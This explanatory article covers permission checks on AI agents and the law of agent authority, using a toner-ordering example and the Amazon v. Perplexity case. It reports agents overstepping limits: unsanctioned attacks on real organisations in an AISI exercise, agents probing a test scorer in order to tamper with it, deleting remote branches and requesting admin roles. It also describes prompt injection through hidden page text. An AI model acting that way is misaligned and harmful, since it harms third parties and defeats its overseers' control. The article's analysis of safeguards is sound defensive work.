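# Limits and permission checks on AI agents that act for a person

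## What does it mean to limit an AI agent's actions before they happen?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model. Given a task, it works out the steps and carries them out through tools, with little or no further direction. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Some of an agent's actions spend money, send messages or delete files, so the people who deploy it have to decide which actions to allow and how to prevent the others.

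### Agents, tools and the parties around them

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as send_email(to, body). Ordinary software around the model (the "host" or "runtime") reads the request, runs the function and puts the result back into the model's input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. In Microsoft's description of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the model receives a list of tool names, descriptions and parameters, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The protocol has no built-in step that checks the call against a policy before it runs.

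An agent's action space is the set of all actions it could take at a given moment. It depends as much on the agent's tools and passwords as on its model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, which expands its action space without anyone deploying new code. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools found in public repositories and created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that change things rather than only read them.

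In the running example, an office manager tells an assistant to "reorder the usual printer toner" and lets it spend up to $500. The assistant can read the firm's email and past orders, browse suppliers' websites and charge the company card. The firm is the principal, the person or business on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is the business or developer that deploys the agent and sets its limits, in this case a company that sells office assistants. The provider hosts the language model that the assistant uses. The toner supplier is a third party, an outsider who deals with the agent.

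These parties see different things, which affects who can impose a limit. In the set-up that *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) analyses, the provider sees the traffic to and from its model but not the agent's tools or what the agent does in the outside world. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, points out that a provider also cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once its model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. Imposing a $500 limit on toner is therefore mostly a job for the operator, whose software connects to the payment function.

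The manager's agreement is less clear than it looks. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that users state goals while agents choose the operations, and that permission for one way of reaching a goal need not cover another. The assistant could reorder from last year's supplier, open an account with a cheaper one and hand over the firm's address and card details, or sign the firm up for a toner subscription at $40 a month. All three would supply the toner and cost less than $500 on the day of the order.

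### Law, contract and software

A law, a contract and a piece of software can all contain the rule "no more than $500", but they have different effects when an AI assistant is about to place an order for $1,900.

A technical limit stops an act before it happens. If an assistant tries to place an order for 1,900 when its ceiling is 500, software compares the two amounts and blocks the order before it reaches the supplier. Laws attach consequences to an act and contracts allocate duties and losses, but neither stops the order from going through. A court may later have to decide whether the firm owes the supplier the money, which depends on whether the assistant had legal authority to bind the firm. The operator's terms might leave the firm to pay for mistaken orders, or promise a refund of anything above the ceiling. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the company supplying an agent answer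 for actions outside the agent's scope, and that the account holder answer for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings, though real terms need not follow this proposal.

The idea that software is a distinct kind of constraint is older than AI agents. *Regulation by Software* (2005), a legal note, describes software as rule-like, potentially opaque, impossible to ignore and vulnerable to sudden failure. These traits also apply to coded limits on agents. A spending limit in code binds even an agent that was never trained on the terms of service. It also blocks a $504 order that is just over the limit, even if a sensible manager would have approved it. If a bug skips the check, the limit has no effect.

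An incident in July 2026 is decent evidence that a prohibition written into a contract does not block an agent's tool call. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, confirmed that some of this activity broke its terms of service, which were in force throughout. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, and a human maintainer stopped it by refusing the code. The incident is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave, because the test conditions were unusual.

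Law and contract still matter for prevention, though indirectly, because a firm that expects its assistant's orders to bind it has a reason to cap those orders in software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ceilings on value, lists of approved counterparties and monitoring as controls that follow from contract law. Once a bad order has gone through, only law and contract can determine who pays for it.

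### Training beforehand, review afterwards

Besides checking an agent's actions before they run, operators can rely on the model's training or review what the agent did. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) contrasts both with a check before execution. Training shifts the model's behaviour overall but can't guarantee any single output, and changing a rule means retraining. Evaluation after the fact finds patterns across finished runs but can't stop an action. Uchibeke works for the company behind the checking system that the paper presents, so the framing is hardly neutral, but the distinction in timing holds regardless.

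Written instructions, like training, don't reliably stop a model from breaking rules. In an internal test, Microsoft gave agents 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, with only safety instructions to restrain them, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small, and Microsoft published it alongside its own checking toolkit, so that exact rate is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Even a much lower rate would be too high for an agent using a company card.

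Reviewing an action afterwards works well when someone can undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a programming agent that may edit files inside the user's project without passing the main check, because the user can review those edits through version control. Payments and emails are harder to undo. In the AISI incident, the unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25, and the institute's security monitoring flagged it on July 28. Staff contained it within about an hour of discovery, but the agent had already sent messages to real people.

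Agents with permission checks still need training. A check can block an order for the wrong toner, but it can't choose the right one, and it also makes mistakes. If it lets through one in twenty dangerous actions, an agent that attempts a hundred will get about five past it, while an agent that attempts two will probably get none.

### The form of a permission check

A permission check sits outside the agent, between the request and the tool. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a description of software for running agents, write it as a function, which in plain words is:

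D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or refuse

The tool is the function the agent requested, and the arguments are the details of the request, such as the supplier, item, and amount. The state is whatever the host has recorded about the run so far. The policy is the set of rules the check applies. "Ask" means the host pauses and asks a person whether to allow the proposed action.

Suppose the operator's policy for the toner task has three parts. The agent may order from suppliers the firm used in the past year as long as total spending stays within $500. It needs the manager's approval to order from a new supplier within the same total. The check refuses everything else, which engineers call default deny.

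| Proposed tool call | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| place_order(regular supplier, 2 cartridges, $180) | nothing spent | allow |
| place_order(regular supplier, 4 cartridges, $360) | $180 already spent | refuse: the total would be $540 |
| place_order(new supplier, 2 cartridges, $150) | nothing spent | ask |
| send_email(new supplier, company card number) | nothing spent | refuse: no rule allows it |

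The $360 order shows why the check should include state. The order is well under the ceiling, so a check that looked only at the tool and its arguments would let it through. Real products vary in how much history they use. Microsoft says its toolkit judges each call individually and does not yet link permitted calls that together do harm. Uchibeke's specification includes the "ask" outcome under the name "escalate", but the accompanying software did not yet implement it in March 2026.

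In each of these designs, the model proposes an action and something else decides whether to allow it. Surapani and colleagues work on the assumption that language models are unreliable at judging authorisation, so a model's output should inform the decision but never settle it. Persuasive text can mislead a model but has no effect on a comparison of two numbers. However, somebody has to have written down the right comparison. The toner policy doesn't capture the word "usual", so it allows an order for two cartridges at $180 from the regular supplier, even if they are for a printer that the firm threw out last spring.

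A second language model can also decide whether to allow an action. It loses some of that firmness but can better judge what the user meant. Claude Code's auto mode works this way for riskier actions. An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same kind of automated review as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. When this check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

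### Why an agent attempts a bad action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might try something dangerous. The most common in their examples is excess initiative, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The toner assistant, for example, might notice a bulk discount and buy a three-year supply. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, Claude was setting up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

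In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, though to an observer this sometimes looks the same as deliberate overreach. A user at Anthropic said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. An office agent makes the same kind of mistake when it buys cartridges for the discarded printer.

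In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect it. This is possible because a language model receives its orders and its reading matter as one stream of text, with no dependable marker of which part carries authority. For example, a supplier's product page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any assistant to ship the order to another address. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because the attacker has no right to spend the firm's money but can use the assistant's right to do so. The programmer Simon Willison worries more about injection than about accidental damage, with good reason, because attackers deliberately look for gaps in a check.

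The remaining possibility is that an agent acts on a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, but incidents that came to light that summer make the category harder to apply. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the exercise they had been set. Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and found recklessness and slanted reasoning but no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports on OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Their most common reason for joining in was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. An agent that pursues the score instead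 of solving the exercise is not quite doing what anyone asked, but it has hardly developed an unrelated goal either, so the difference between excess initiative and a goal of its own seems to be one of degree.

A permission check does not have to determine which of the four applies. It blocks the $1,900 order for exceeding the ceiling, whether the agent went beyond its task, misread a price or followed a planted instruction. But the check can stop a bad action only if that action differs from a good one in some respect that the policy covers. A policy with no rule about addresses would allow a $180 order to an attacker's address.

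Engineers in two other fields have long worked with decision-makers they do not trust. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some of its attempts can do damage. In a self-driving car, the software that picks a path may be too complicated to verify fully. In both cases, engineers can restrict the decision-maker to approved actions by adding a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that fails with something safer, such as braking. Surapani and colleagues treat AI agents the same way, calling the agent "not an inherently trusted decision-maker". The comparison is imperfect because a car's checker can calculate roughly where braking will leave the car, while no equation predicts what will happen after an agent sends an email.

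## When is a person bound by what the agent does?

If the firm refuses to pay for a toner order that its assistant placed, a court has to decide whether the order bound the firm. For a human assistant, the court applies agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. The standard American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts rely on heavily although it is not a statute.

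### Actual and apparent authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct towards it, that the principal wants it to act that way. The agent must hold that belief when it acts, so an instruction that was clear last month may not be enough today.

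Principals never list every act they authorize, so part of actual authority is implied. Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver taking a package across the country for someone may buy fuel on that person's account without asking.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example closer to the toner order. At 3 p.m. a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive option, since the boss stressed the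 urgency and gave no other direction.

Implied authority does not cover terms unrelated to the errand. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and the seller adds a clause that sends Paul's old, unrelated injury claims to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary purchase agreement, but not one with that clause. Software that accepts a merchant's terms in order to check out could easily run into the same problem.

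Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a person has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the person has authority to act for the principal, and that belief traces back to the principal's own words or conduct. An article on AI shopping agents by the law firm FBT Gibbons mistakenly calls apparent authority "a subset of actual authority", in a sentence that goes on to describe implied authority. The Restatement's contents list puts actual and apparent authority under separate topics, and either can exist without the other. For example, a buyer whose company dismissed them on Monday has no actual authority on Tuesday, but under section 3.11 a supplier who hasn't heard about the dismissal can go on relying on the buyer's authority for as long as that remains reasonable.

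### Why software fits only by analogy

All of these rules assume that the agent is a person. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Powell finds that the Restatement treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. Agency also requires consent on both sides, and Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent. So lawyers who discuss an AI agent's "authority" are borrowing a doctrine meant for people. Kolt (2026) bases a long analysis on agency law in *Governing AI Agents* but states in a footnote that he is not applying it directly.

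Whether the firm is bound may depend on how far a court treats the toner assistant like a human one. If the court sees it as only a tool, like a fax machine, then whatever it sends looks like the firm's own act, and the firm has little room to argue that the assistant exceeded its authority. If the court reasons as it would about a human assistant, the firm can make that argument. The supplier may then be worse off than it would be with a human, because a person who exceeds their authority can become liable for the deal, while software has no money to pay with.

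Section 2.01 is also awkwardly worded for this case, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and a language model may not believe anything in the relevant sense. A court would probably ask instead what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions, which is already most of the test in section 2.02.

### The disputed toner purchase

FBT Gibbons works through a dispute over the running example's instruction to reorder the usual printer toner. Suppose the operator has loosened the earlier policy and now lets the assistant buy an equivalent product from any supplier without asking, up to a total of $500. The usual cartridges are out of stock. The assistant buys two compatible ones from a new merchant for $230, adds $45 for overnight delivery and charges the company card. The office manager sees the $275 charge and calls it unauthorised.

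Every setting allowed this purchase, but whether the assistant had actual authority for it depends on facts that the settings don't contain. If the printer had run out of toner the day before a deadline, overnight delivery looks much like the $150 courier. If there were three spare cartridges in the cupboard, it looks like waste, and a sensible human assistant would have asked before switching brands. The word "usual" also counts against a substitute, though perhaps not decisively when the usual product is unavailable. Section 2.02 also takes into account circumstances of which the agent has notice. Software with access to the firm's whole mailbox could have notice of things a human assistant might never have seen, such as a two-year-old email about off-brand toner ruining a printer.

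Permission and authority may not match, partly because different people create them. The operator may have written the substitution rule as a default that the manager never saw, but authority has to come from the firm. If the manager ticked a box marked "allow substitutes", that is fairly good evidence of what the firm wanted, while a default the manager never saw is hardly any evidence.

An assistant's actual authority can also be wider than its software allows. Suppose the manager writes to the assistant that the auditors arrive on Friday and it should get toner by then whatever the cost. That probably gives it actual authority to spend $540, but the software will still block the purchase because the message doesn't change the spending limit in the code. This leaves the firm without toner but doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

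Whether the merchant can hold the firm to an order depends partly on what the merchant could see. Suppose a bug skips the check on the $1,900 order and the order goes to the regular supplier. The firm opened the account, put its card on file and paid for a year of orders that the assistant placed. A supplier could reasonably conclude that the assistant is authorized to buy toner, and a $500 limit in the operator's settings doesn't weaken that conclusion if the supplier never saw the limit. The size of the order might weaken it, though, because the assistant usually spends about $180, and a careful supplier might call the firm before shipping ten times as much.

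The new merchant in the $275 dispute has a weaker claim of apparent authority because it has no history with the firm. FBT Gibbons observes that such a merchant may see only a request from an agent that a platform recognises, so its belief that the agent had authority rests on signals the platform chose to send. The merchant could reply that the firm made those signals possible by giving the platform its card. It is hard to predict how a court would treat that argument. A signed payment mandate that showed the merchant the limit would make it much harder for either side to claim ignorance.

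Section 2.06 of the Restatement covers the related case of an agent who conceals that it is acting for anyone. The principal can't then rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have assumed. In AI shopping, the merchant usually sees the firm's name and card but may not know that software chose the goods. The section's wording doesn't cover that case, but its reasoning seems to apply, since the merchant can't see the private instructions there either.

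### Contracts through electronic agents

Doubts about authority aside, the firm can't escape the toner contract merely because no human looked at the order. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, two "electronic agents" can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Every US state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

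Section 14 doesn't address whether the machine stayed within its instructions. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. But the comment's example is a computer that orders stock within parameters someone has set, and the hard cases involve orders outside those parameters. The drafters foresaw programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

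Section 10, on errors, is narrower than commentators tend to suggest. As enacted in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, it covers an "error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The rule therefore applies only if the user made the error and the electronic agent is someone else's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section more broadly, as a significant protection for people who shop through AI agents. It says they may avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error".

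The rule was meant for a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated checkout. If the checkout gives no chance to catch the slip, the shopper can get out of the order if they notify the shop promptly, return the goods or follow the shop's instructions about them, and have not benefited from them. The rule doesn't cover the firm whose own assistant picks the wrong toner, because no individual has made an error in dealing with the merchant's system. Under the official comment, a mistake by the electronic agent is a "system error", governed mostly by the ordinary law of mistake. A confirmation page on the merchant's site would probably defeat a claim under the rule anyway, even if the assistant clicked straight through it.

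The popular reading is right in some cases. If a retailer runs the shopping assistant itself, a customer who mistypes a quantity is dealing with another person's electronic agent, and the retailer can't remove the protection by contract. The protection is less certain for a customer who makes the same mistake with an independent assistant. The assistant's operator is also another person, but under section 10 the customer must notify the person whose agent it was and return the goods to them, which makes much more sense if that person is the seller.

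Another rule in Section 10 may be more useful to a firm. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in their messages and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. For example, a firm and its regular supplier could agree to confirm any order above $500 by telephone. This would help more with a garbled quantity than with a correctly transmitted order for the wrong product, because the section covers only errors that occur in transmission.

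### Getting the money back

A buyer who owes the merchant nothing may still have trouble recovering a payment from the bank. The American rules depend on the payment method, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Tang, 2026), an article from the law firm Goodwin Procter.

Suppose the manager uses a similar assistant at home, gives it access to a personal bank account and tells it to spend no more than $500, but it sends $1,900. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The $500 instruction therefore gives the manager very little protection against the bank. That protection starts when the bank learns that the manager has withdrawn the assistant's access.

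For credit cards, the agency-law categories apply again under Regulation Z, so a charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This gives the manager more room to dispute the charge, though Tang thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and this right may matter more in practice. It might cover substitute toner that the manager sends straight back to the shop. Tang expects some customers to use this right to get out of purchases they regret, and merchants to bear the loss.

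Businesses have less protection when they send money by wire. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody at the firm authorised it.

A prompt injection attack makes the consumer rules harder to apply. The manager gave credentials to the assistant, not to the attacker whose hidden text steered it, so it is unclear whether the case resembles a trusted helper going too far or a thief using a stolen password. FBT Gibbons points out that fraud systems look for stolen credentials and hijacked accounts, so they are a poor guide when the account, the card and the agent are all genuine.

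None of these rules resolves disputes between the user and the company that supplies the agent. Tang gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every preference the traveller selected but leaving only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Such disputes would have to be decided case by case under common-law principles, using evidence of what the user said and any surviving records.

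### Rulings and rules outside the United States

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which decided less than people often suppose. A passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It said the passenger could claim the reduction after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation.

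The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of its information. It did not hold that the chatbot had authority to bind the airline, and the chatbot bought and sold nothing. Desai and Riedl describe the episode as software promising a price that the airline did not want to offer, which makes it sound more like a contract case than it was. The case is good evidence that "the bot did it" is a weak defence, but it is little help in deciding whether a person is bound by an agent's purchase, such as the toner.

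The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) comes much closer. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body that drafts trade law, and its model laws have no force until a country enacts them. This one mostly avoids the question of whether software can have authority. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

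In the toner example, the firm would probably have to honour the $275 order, since nothing about it would seem odd to a merchant. An order for 400 cartridges from a three-person office might be different. Apparent authority would give a similar result with the regular supplier, but under this approach a court doesn't have to ask what a language model believed or what the firm conveyed to a merchant it had never heard of.

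### Can agency law discipline software?

Agency law also tries to control agents through duties and penalties. Kolt argues that it is better at identifying the problems with AI agents than at solving them. It explains that an instruction like "make $1 million on a retail web platform" is dangerous because it lets the agent decide which customers to target and how. A human agent who abused that discretion could lose pay, reputation or liberty, but the threat of those losses doesn't by default deter software. Giving software its own financial interest so that penalties could deter it would create the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which penalties would do little to fix even if software responded to them.

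People can't keep up with monitoring software that acts at great speed and scale, and other AI agents set to monitor it may share its weaknesses. Kolt would therefore put liability on the companies and people around the agent, according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. He also warns against copying agency law too literally, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on control, and an operator might escape liability by controlling its agent less.

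Desai and Riedl accept much of this diagnosis, including the point about penalties, but they think Kolt underrates engineering. They use agency law as a list of harms and look for software that avoids them. Their main candidate is the application programming interface (API), the fixed format in which one program makes requests of another. In one of their examples, a historian named Marla asks an agent for references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that rival pricing programs have bid up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company's system declines the purchase because the price exceeds Marla's credit limit.

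That is an advantage over law, at least for limits that someone can write as a number. The $275 toner order would still pass the credit check, the merchant's API and the $500 ceiling. For errors of that size, Desai and Riedl say merchants will refuse requests from a company whose agents cause too many returns and chargebacks. But this works by putting pressure on a company that cares about money, which is close to what Kolt wants from liability.

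They also assume that an agent can't buy anything unless the seller cooperates. Kolt's opening example is OpenAI's Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled through web pages much as a person would. A shop could sell to such an agent without having agreed to deal with software, and Amazon has gone to court to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site.

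## What can websites and AI providers forbid by contract?

Perplexity's shopping agent works inside Amazon accounts with the account holders' permission but against Amazon's wishes. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is therefore the main American test of what happens when a user permits an action and the website forbids it. The case also produced the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

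### The complaint and the injunction

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can search Amazon, compare products and place orders. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Software usually identifies itself with a user-agent string, a label it sends when it requests a page. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon spot and block the Assistant. Amazon alleges that Comet instead presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* reports that Amazon says it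 told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 to stop.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The statute also carries criminal liability, so a broad reading would have consequences well beyond shopping.

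On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that the customers' permission was probably not enough once Amazon had refused permission. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a rival social network that had entered Facebook accounts with the users' consent also needed Facebook's. The order also required Perplexity to delete customer data that its agent had collected behind the login page. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

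### Why the user counted as the visitor

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. It held that Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whose permission mattered.

The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and they looked at which machine had done so. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon sends a page to the browser on the customer's own computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The customer's browser then makes the next request to Amazon. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had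 caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine.

Amazon argued that the Assistant's conduct was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store. The court answered that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person accessing the computer was the customer. Courts also resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users who used an agent to shop.

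An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money can't repair, and the judges found Amazon's case on this point weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, and had also raised security concerns, which did not convince the court. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

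The distinction between machines makes the ruling easy to apply to Comet, but it is an odd basis for a general rule. Suppose the toner assistant logs in to a supplier's website with the firm's account. The ruling helps the operator if the assistant runs in a browser on the office manager's computer. It may not help if the assistant places the same order from a browser in the operator's data centre, because the operator's machine then contacts the supplier directly. The manager might not know which kind of assistant the firm has bought.

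### What remains open

The court left open the possibility that, on other facts, an AI company's control of its agent could amount to entering the website's servers. It did not rule on claims in contract or tort (civil wrongs outside contract). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court did not decide the issues of authorization or the $5,000 loss, and that its findings concern only Amazon's chances of success on an early record. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its users through "private terms of service".

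That footnote leaves users somewhat exposed, because if they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. So a company may still be liable when its customers operate the tool it supplies. Similarly, the court in *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings* held that a party who directs or induces someone else's CFAA violation may itself be liable, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. This would help Amazon only if it could first show that its customers lacked authorization.

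Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The court refused on September 10, and no judge asked for a vote. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, without deciding whether Amazon should win them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

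### Whose permission should count?

Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that courts should stop considering where the software runs and presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right of access. The presumption would fail if the company behind the agent used the session for its own purposes. Under this test, the operator of the toner assistant could log in to the supplier's site and buy cartridges, but it would need the supplier's permission to copy customer-only prices and sell them to other firms.

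Wu's best support is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the department's policy limited the purpose of his searches but not his access to the database. Wu argues that a rule against shopping with an agent is similar, since it restricts how customers use an account that remains open to them.

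The comparison is weaker where a website has put up a technical barrier. Amazon put one up against Comet, and Perplexity allegedly disguised the Assistant to get past it. Wu calls such a barrier a contract term "dressed in code", because the customer's password still worked. But *Van Buren* expressly left open whether limits of this kind count, and a site owner could reasonably reply that a password check is code too. Wu's test also depends on an instruction that the website never sees. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest in litigation, but that is a slow and expensive way to find out what a visitor is doing.

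Site owners have reasons to want control beforehand. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Associated Press and The New York Times, told the Ninth Circuit that advertisers pay for human readers, and that publishers can't measure their audiences accurately if they can't tell agents from subscribers. It gave the example of Salon, an online magazine that lost a mid-sized advertiser over concerns about non-human visitors.

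Perplexity replies that Amazon is protecting its advertising from agents that "don't have eyeballs". Amazon denied this in a filing quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026), and said it worried that its reputation would suffer if customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery. Advertising probably played some part, since Amazon earned more than $68 billion from it in 2025. But the security concern could still be valid, because an agent inside a logged-in account can see a good deal of information and spend money.

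A website that can recognise an agent can also refuse it, so requiring agents to identify themselves is less of a compromise than it looks. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) counted 99 named agents that Amazon tells to stay off its entire site. Perplexity therefore had a good reason to keep the Assistant anonymous, and the underlying dispute is whether a shop may turn away a paying customer because of the software the customer uses. Goldman thinks there is no easy answer. If the law backs every such refusal, people will have to check each site's terms before sending an agent there, and site owners will claim more control than they need. But owners do need some power to refuse hostile traffic, which they would lose if the law backed no refusals at all.

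Amazon restricts other companies' AI agents on its own site, but its Buy for Me agent shops on other retailers' sites. Amazon says that the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

### Terms between the user and the agent's supplier

A website's terms bind the people who accept them. The companies that supply an agent also set terms for its use. In the toner example, the provider's terms bind the operator that builds on its model, and the operator's terms bind the firm. These terms can prohibit certain uses, require the user to supervise the agent, make the user responsible for its purchases and limit what the supplier owes if something goes wrong.

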